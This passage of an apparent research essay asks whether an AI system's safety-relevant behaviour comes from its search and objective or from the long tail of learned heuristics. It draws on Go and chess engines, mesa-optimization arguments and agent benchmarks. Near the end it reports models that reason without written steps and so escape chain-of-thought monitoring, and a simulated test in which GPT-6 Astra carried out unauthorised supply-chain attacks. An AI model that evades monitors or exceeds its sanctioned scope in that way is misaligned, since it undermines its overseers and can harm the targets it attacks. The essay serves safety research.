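| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts and got worse on 2. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that hadn't seen the solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first set may simply have taught the players to look for stranger moves. A puzzle also counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

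In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 when a black pawn advances to h6 to attack it. The grandmaster moved the bishop directly to e3. The detour matters because White later sacrifices the queen, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it is not.

Schut and colleagues could explain each puzzle, but they had trouble saying what the puzzles for a single concept had in common. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to apply ideas that nobody could state as a rule. Such knowledge could improve their chess without helping anyone recognize when AlphaZero's evaluation is wrong.

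### KataGo's evaluation of rings

Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo's network for the source of its mistake with ring-shaped groups. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was closed in one and open in the other, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. Even so, the network's evaluations of the two positions could differ greatly.

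In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared this network with a newer version that had trained on ring positions. As a check, they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed no unusual change.

The channels may only carry the result of an earlier mistake, because the newer network already differed clearly from the old one a few layers before. Wang and colleagues suggest trying edits to the channels, which could show whether they cause the misjudgement.

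KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the mistake might be counting the same liberties repeatedly. A group's *liberties* are the empty points next to it, and a group with many liberties is hard to capture. Wu's hypothesis is that information about liberties travels around the ring, and the network doesn't detect when it has returned to a point already counted. If each stone added its own liberties to a running total and passed the total on, the result would be correct at the end of a row of stones, but in a ring the total would keep going round. Three liberties would become six and then nine, and the group would look very safe.

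If Wu is right, the blind spot comes from a compact rule that works for almost every group, rather than from a missing special case. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because networks that had learned to handle some rings still failed on others, and the vision transformer had the same weakness even though it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour.

Go networks can struggle even with *ladders*, a tactic that beginners learn early. In a ladder, one player keeps escaping, the other keeps threatening to capture, and each has only one sensible move at every step. The sequence runs diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, until the fleeing stones reach the edge or other stones, so the result can depend on a stone on the opposite side of the board. According to Wang and colleagues, Go programs sometimes misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits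 per move. KataGo avoids the problem with a hand-written routine that works out ladders and adds the result to the network's input, but programmers can do this only for weaknesses they already know about.

### Why ordinary positions rarely reveal these mistakes

Suppose a certain kind of position occurs once in 100,000. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on 30,000 positions, and a sample of that size has a 74% chance of containing none of this kind. A larger sample would include some, but they would barely change the average score. If a probe's error on these positions were three standard deviations, its r² would fall by only 0.00009.

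Interpreting features has the same problem, because researchers usually work out what a feature means from the positions that activate it most strongly. Lin and colleagues analysed their features on data equivalent to about 1.6 million positions from online games. A pattern that occurs once in 10 million positions would probably be missing from that data.

People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings before they trained a program to beat it. They could compare open and closed rings only because they already knew that rings were the problem. Otherwise, nobody would have had a reason to pick out two or three of the network's roughly 10,000 channels.

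## Whether safety-relevant content lies in the search, the objective or the long tail

A programmer who read KataGo's search code and objective would learn that the program is designed to win at Go, but not that it misjudges ring-shaped groups. Whether the compact parts of a system contain what matters for safety therefore depends on the question, and at least four different questions come up in this debate.

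| Question | Answer for KataGo | Parts that determine the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system aim at? | Winning at Go | The objective |
| What can it do? | Beat any human in an ordinary even game | The network and the search |
| Where does it fail? | In positions with rings, among others | Mostly the network, though a longer search removes some failures |
| What would it do in a rare situation? | Often ignore a ring that is in danger | The network, unless the search reaches the end of the fight |

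For KataGo, the last two questions have almost the same answer, because the worst it can do in a strange position is play a bad move. The answers differ for a system with more freedom. A failure is a bad result by the system's own objective, but an agent with access to a company's computers could achieve its objective very efficiently in a way that its developers had never seen and would have forbidden.

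People who disagree about where the danger lies are often answering different questions. Those who fear that AI will competently pursue the wrong goal are asking about its aims and abilities, while those who fear accidents are asking about its failures. Some think the answers that matter are in the search and its objective, some think they are in the long tail, and others think nobody can divide them between the parts.

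### Search and objective as the source of danger

The case for the compact parts starts with the claim that training tends to produce search, and part of the argument for that claim is about compression. A network trained on a single long maze could store every turn, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a general method for finding paths takes less space to describe. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it has seen only one.

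They add an argument about variety, which measures optimisation in bits. One bit is enough to halve the number of options. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the system will face N situations that each require completely different behaviour. Bits that go directly into behaviour have to be split N ways. Bits that go into learning a search pay off in every situation. If the search supplies x bits whenever the system uses it, and learning it costs f(x) bits, each situation gets

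(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, let P be 1,000,000, and let a search that supplies 20 bits cost 400,000 bits to learn.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 + 20 = 620 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 6 + 20 = 26 |

Search is wasteful in the first row and clearly worthwhile in the last. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The most important one for chess is the assumption that no two situations have anything in common. Being a rook ahead is good in a huge number of positions, so a network that learns this once can use it in all of them. The long tail is therefore easier to learn than the formula suggests.

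*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) objects that a short program can still need a lot of computation. Human programmers like short programs because they save programming time, and the shortest program for a hard problem is often one that tries many options. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, regardless of the length of its description, so any computation it uses for search is unavailable for finding a better direct answer.

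Vendrov's example budget is 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Suppose a chess network with this budget looked at every line of three half-moves, with 30 legal moves in each position, for a total of 27,000 lines. It could use about 185,000 operations on each line, instead of 5 billion on the current position. If it had to hold all the lines in memory at once, each would get less than four bytes.

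Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They expected pressure for short descriptions to favour learned search, and pressure for fast computation to favour heuristics worked out during training. So the disagreement is about which pressure is stronger in practice. Vendrov thinks gradient descent selects for short descriptions far too weakly, if at all, to outweigh the extra computation that search needs.

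Vendrov allows for exceptions. Randomly generated mazes, for example, have few regularities to exploit, so a network may have no method more efficient than search. The Sokoban networks fit this exception well, and they can also reuse the same weights for each planning step.

John Wentworth replied in the comments that he uses "search" for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan, even if it doesn't try many options. People solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and Wentworth counts this as search. Vendrov estimates that people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and would not call that very search-like.

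This is partly a disagreement about what "search" means, but it affects how much we can learn from chess. Vendrov's argument about compute is strong against a network that enumerates thousands of lines, but much weaker against one that breaks a problem into smaller ones. Wentworth means the second kind of search, which has little in common with AlphaZero's loop, so results about that loop are weaker evidence about it.

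The next claim is that a system becomes dangerous by choosing plans according to how well they score on an objective. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a network could run a powerful optimisation procedure that its programmers never intended, and take extreme actions to score highly on its own objective. They are most concerned about objectives and procedures that carry over to the real world.

That condition explains why Stockfish is harmless. It searches through plans better than any human, but its plans consist only of chess moves. A dangerous planner would also need a broad world model and a wide range of actions. In a modern AI system, the world model is learned and very large, so even on this account the danger does not come from the compact parts alone.

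It is also unclear whether danger requires search. A thermostat acts to reduce the difference between the current temperature and the desired one, without considering alternatives. Vendrov suspects that search is more likely than this kind of control to go catastrophically wrong in new situations, but adds that both could be lethal in a sufficiently capable system. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to a coherent goal, but note that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

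The argument also requires an objective that is small enough to find and read. AlphaZero's objective consists of three numbers. A learned objective may be much longer, because training can save computation by building in *proxies*, things that usually go along with the real goal. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain needs much less computation to avoid it.

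Limited computation makes learned search less likely, and it also makes the objective messier if search does appear. Researchers may then have to find many small objectives and learn how the system trades them off. But a list of human drives is still far shorter than a hundred million parameters, so a messy objective need not belong to the long tail.

Someone who has read the objective and the search code might also be unable to predict what the system does. Vendrov mentions the 3n+1 procedure, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 26, it reaches 1 in 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Vendrov speculates that a large, opaque network could be easier to predict in new situations than a short program that searches. Some facts about a search program's behavior are still easy to predict, such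 as that a chess engine will beat an amateur, even though its individual moves are hard to predict.

People who think the danger lies in the objective treat the long tail as neutral knowledge that helps the system predict what will score well. This seems right in an example from Hubinger and colleagues, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks doors would go to a door, while one that seeks red things would go to a red object. Both would navigate equally well, so all the danger would lie in the difference between two very short objectives.

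Some knowledge is tied to a particular goal. Leela's evaluation of positions, for example, would be of little use for a different goal, which is why it is so difficult to change a search's goal while keeping its heuristics.

This first position would be seriously weakened if researchers found the objective inside a network, confirmed that the network's search used it, and still could not predict which outcomes the system brought about. Something similar happens on a very small scale in Leela's network, whose last layers sometimes discard the move that its look-ahead supports. But the outer search usually recovers that move, so Leela as a whole still does what its objective would suggest.

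### Stored judgements and rare situations

The case for the long tail starts from the fact that most searches stop before the end. NicholasKees and janus suggest asking where a system's bits of optimisation come from. Finding one solution among 2^N takes N bits. Suppose learned heuristics narrow 2^40 possible plans (about a trillion) down to 2^10 (about a thousand), and the search compares those and picks one. The heuristics have supplied 30 bits and the search only 10.

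Counting bits doesn't show which part matters more for safety. Most of the first 30 bits may rule out nonsense, such as plans that give away the queen for nothing, while the last 10 could decide between a plan that harms people and one that does not. But the search picks the plan with the highest score, and if it stops early, that score is also a learned estimate.

Supporters of this position also argue that harm mostly happens in unusual situations. Suppose people give an AI system 100 million tasks a day, and one in 10 million involves a kind of situation it handles badly. That kind of situation would come up ten times a day, but a random test of 100,000 tasks would almost certainly miss it.

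Even a known objective may give little guidance in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues consider a design, essentially that of AlphaZero, in which programmers write a powerful search and train a network to predict the objective. This design removes some ways for the system to end up with a different goal, but they note that training still doesn't determine the network's predictions in situations unlike those it trained on.

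A good reply is that errors in the long tail usually make a system worse at everything. KataGo's mistake about rings causes it to lose without making it skilful at some other game. A system with many such errors would be unreliable, but unlikely to carry out a long plan against its developers' wishes, since that requires getting many steps right.

A simple calculation shows when the reply works. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, and each one moves some side effect, such as the amount of personal data it collects, up or down by one unit. If errors in its evaluation push each decision up or down at random, they will mostly cancel out, and the total will typically be within a few hundred of zero. If the errors slightly favor one direction, so that 60% of the decisions go up, they will add up to a total of around 2,000, which looks like the result of a goal.

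The maze network that often went to the top-right corner made errors of the second kind. It was competent at reaching the wrong place because the cheese had always been near that corner during training. That regularity in the training data takes only one sentence to describe. So when learned errors add up to competent pursuit of an unintended goal, the cause may well be simple to describe, even if its effects are spread over many parameters.

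The reply doesn't cover accidents, though. A system that gives medical advice or controls a power grid can kill people simply by being wrong, so it is more dangerous when it is worse at its job.

Errors can also hide a bad objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. Its learned world model wrongly represents the dirt it removes as destroyed, so the robot cleans well and seems perfectly safe. Correcting that error, which is all that kept the robot harmless, makes it stop cleaning and look for ways to destroy things, even though its objective and search stay the same.

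Another problem with the long-tail position is that it can explain anything. Any finite computation, including a perfect tree search, can be broken down into a large enough collection of small special rules. To be useful, the position has to rule something out.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* makes some testable predictions. One concerns the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Programmers usually solve it with a short procedure that finds the best value for every smaller weight limit and builds up from there. The post predicts that a network trained on small versions of the problem will not discover this procedure and will use heuristics that only partly resemble it. It also predicts that a general language model will use different internal mechanisms for chess and Go, although the same tree search can play both.

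In the comments, one reader expected a network with enough layers to learn the standard knapsack procedure. The reply was that such a result would change the post's view of learned optimisation "quite a bit". Another reader cited experiments in which a 12-layer transformer learned new functions from a few examples in its input. Its predictions closely matched those of a small network trained on the same examples with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. This match would be hard to explain with stored answers, but it doesn't prove the transformer ran gradient descent internally.

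For safety, a more direct test would be to write down a system's objective and use it to predict the system's actions in thousands of situations unlike any in its training. If the predictions were almost always right, the long tail would contain little that couldn't be inferred from the objective. Such predictions would have been wrong for KataGo in many positions with rings of stones.

### When the parts have no separate content

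Both positions assume that a system's objective and knowledge are in separate places. Rohin Shah, who doubted that retargeting would work, also doubts that trained systems will divide cleanly into an objective and a set of abilities. A system without this division could still be very capable in new areas, but it would not obviously be pursuing any single objective when it met something unfamiliar.

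People seem to be like this. Someone may want a family for years, then decide that public service is more fulfilling, and it would be hard to say whether their goal changed or they learned something about a goal they had all along. A system like this might be open to persuasion, but it wouldn't necessarily be safer, because it might also drift towards goals nobody had checked.

For example, in a game with points, move A might lead to 53 points but leave the player exposed, while move B leads to 50 points and safety. One program's objective counts only points, but its evaluation overrates safe positions by 5. Another program evaluates positions correctly, but its objective adds 5 points for being safe at the end. Both score A at 53 and B at 55, so both play B. An observer who sees only the move can't tell whether a program has a wrong evaluation or an unusual objective.

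The observer could tell them apart by letting both programs search to the end of the game. The first would find the true results and switch to A, while the second would still play B. Researchers can run this kind of test on a chess engine. Leela's network ranks cautious moves above a winning sacrifice in some puzzles, but a short outer search nearly always chooses the sacrifice. The caution is therefore a mistake in the learned parts rather than a second goal alongside winning.

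In a single network without an outer search, nobody knows how to extend the search while leaving everything else the same, so the two descriptions could fit all the available evidence equally well. Hubinger and colleagues give another example, in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds. A system that values button presses and one that values light would both press the button as often as possible. Unplugging the lamp might reveal the difference, but only if the system noticed the change.

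The cleaning robot also supports this position. Its safety depends on the combination of its objective and its false belief, so a researcher who examined each separately could miss what makes the robot safe.

NicholasKees and janus give a reason to expect training to keep the parts separate. They compare a network to a computer program, which programmers divide into functions that exchange only a few values, so that changing one function doesn't break the others. Training might favour similar modules because a small change to a tangled network is more likely to damage something that already works. Like Wentworth, they expect a search that can take different targets to be useful for subproblems.

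*Clarifying mesa-optimization* expects today's networks to use a messy stack of heuristics that borrow from several clean algorithms, and to get better at this gradually as they grow. The post calls an algorithm "clean" if it applies the same simple step repeatedly, or if somebody could easily write it as a short program. If this is right, there would be no moment at which a model starts to search and no separate search module to find. The Sokoban networks are a partial counterexample because they use the same few weights to extend every path, though parts of these networks remain unexplained.

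Two successful edits would together count against the third position. In the first, researchers would replace one component of a network, and the system would pursue a different outcome with the same skill across many tasks. In the second, they would damage another component, and the system would pursue the same outcome with less skill. The cheese edits in the maze network come closest to the first, but they worked only partly.

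### A short loop around a very large model

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* doubts that results from small game-playing networks reveal much about how large models plan. It compares using them this way to studying how babies plan their hand movements to learn how adults would plan to take over the world. The parts of a language-model agent do look quite different from those of a chess engine.

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to a language model, carries out the action the model writes, such as running a command, and adds the result to the text. This basic loop is as short as a textbook chess search and continues until the model stops or the budget runs out.

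| Part | AlphaZero | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Hand-written tree search | A hand-written loop, plus any comparison of options inside the model or in its written reasoning |
| Evaluation | A separate output of the network | The model's judgement, sometimes with the help of tests or scores |
| Policy prior | A separate output of the network | The model's probabilities for what to write next |
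| World model | Exact rules | The model's expectations, corrected by what actually happens |
| Objective | Three numbers | Instructions in ordinary language, plus whatever preferences training produced |

Unlike a tree search, the agent loop often can't undo its actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email. AlphaZero can examine a terrible move thousands of times without playing it. If an agent is to compare options before acting, it therefore has to do so mostly within the model, or in a safe copy of the environment.

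Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to measure how well models choose experiments in AI research. The setup resembles the engine experiments in which researchers kept the search and replaced the network. One model, the Researcher, described each experiment in words, and another, the Coder, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The Coder was always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, while 20 models served as the Researcher in turn. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip.

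The setup resembles a search, where each experiment is like a visit and its score on a validation set is like an evaluation. At the end, the Researcher selects one submission to be scored on hidden test data. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same eight tasks and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline. Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the expert needed 40 hours of experiments to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

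| Researcher | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 |

The two oldest models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, used a simpler version of the loop, so o1 is a better baseline. Between o1 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about 33-fold with the same Coder and budget. The individual figures are uncertain (the 95% range for Opus 5.5 is 1.15 to 4.37), but the increase is far too large to be noise.

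Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether separating the two roles had distorted the results. When Opus 4.8 designed the experiments and wrote the code as a single agent, its multiplier was 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from 0.84.

In these tasks, the system's abilities depended overwhelmingly on the learned model. This matches the chess results but doesn't show that those abilities come from the long tail. Replacing Leela's network leaves its tree search in place, but replacing the Researcher also replaces any search that takes place in its reasoning. Opus 5.5 could therefore be better because it knows more about experiments, compares them more carefully, or both.

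Giving the same model more time to think comes closer to changing only the search. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 in a version of the loop that didn't let it sit idle during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text). Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as in the normal loop at the highest setting, and the run cost 53% more. The difference could be chance, since the 95% range is 0.86 to 2.18, although the multiplier also rose across the lower settings. The model often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment finished and listed conditions for stopping it early. The extra thinking was therefore look-ahead, but the quality of the predictions still depended on what the model had learned.

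Those predictions are far from perfect. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from guessing the previous score and the lowest error that random variation would allow. An agent that plans several experiments ahead has to base each prediction on the one before it, as MuZero does with its learned model.

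The experiments also show that learned judgement affects how well a simple selection rule works. The experiment with the best score tends to be a lucky one. The strongest human experts measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, although the loop allowed it to.

TasteVal's main tasks still shared one advantage with chess, an exact score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed it by withholding the scoring rule, the validation data and all scores from the models, telling them only that their submissions would be scored in the end.

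| Researcher | Multiplier with the scoring rule | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both multipliers fell by half or more. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the human experts in the comparison had worked with the scoring rule. In almost every run, the models built their own test data to judge their progress. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test, whereas Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real scores poorly.

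So when the exact objective was missing, each model had to supply a substitute from what it had learned, and the search then optimised that substitute. Exact objectives are often missing outside benchmarks. No rule defines when a product has become easier to use, so an agent given that task has to judge for itself whether the product is better and when to stop. In chess, checkmate can override a wrong evaluation, but only people or later events can correct this agent's judgement.

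This gives the long tail a bigger role in what an agent aims at than it has in AlphaZero, where the developers' definition of a win stays fixed whatever the network learns. It also supports the third position, because the agent's idea of "easier to use" is part of both its objective and its knowledge, so a mistake in it would be hard to attribute to just one of them.

Researchers can still see some of an agent's search when the model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, but models now depend on this less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published new measurements in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For the models AISI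 had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes.

This resembles the progress of chess networks that play without a tree search. In both cases, the model may recognise more types of problem, or it may carry out more steps internally. The second explanation would make it more plausible that the network contains a compact procedure.

There is evidence that both may contribute. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps if their base model has a lower *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lowering it requires better predictions about every kind of text, as one would expect from a network that keeps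 adding to its long tail. But a general procedure for working things out would also improve predictions, so the result doesn't rule one out.

Wang, Pachocki and colleagues also found that some changes to the network's design improved reasoning without written steps. One possible change that is especially relevant to the argument about learned search is the *looped transformer*, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing each piece of text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra uses this design.

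In 2022, one of the main arguments against finding search in transformers was that they would need a separate copy of every repeated step. A looped transformer needs only one copy, like the Sokoban networks. Its computation is still limited, so Vendrov's objection would remain. But search would take up far fewer of its parameters, and the older argument would no longer fully apply to one of the strongest models of 2026.

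None of these experiments shows what an agent would do in a rare situation. AISI studied one such situation in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated cybersecurity test and asked it only to complete the test. The model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services that the target relies on. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. To see what the model would attempt, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

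The result counts against the idea that mistakes only make a system weaker, because the model's actions were skilled and served the task. Otherwise, each position can explain the result. The model may have searched for a way to complete the test, with an objective that didn't include staying within the test's limits. Or it may have learned which targets are off limits from many separate examples, none of which resembled this test closely enough. If the model doesn't store its objective in a separate place, these two explanations could describe the same fact.

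Researchers could try to tell the first two explanations apart by changing details of the simulation, such as the type of software or the wording of the task, while keeping the goal and the most effective route to it the same. If the model broke the limits about equally often in every version, that would suggest a general tendency with a compact description. If the rate varied widely across versions, the long tail would be the more likely explanation.
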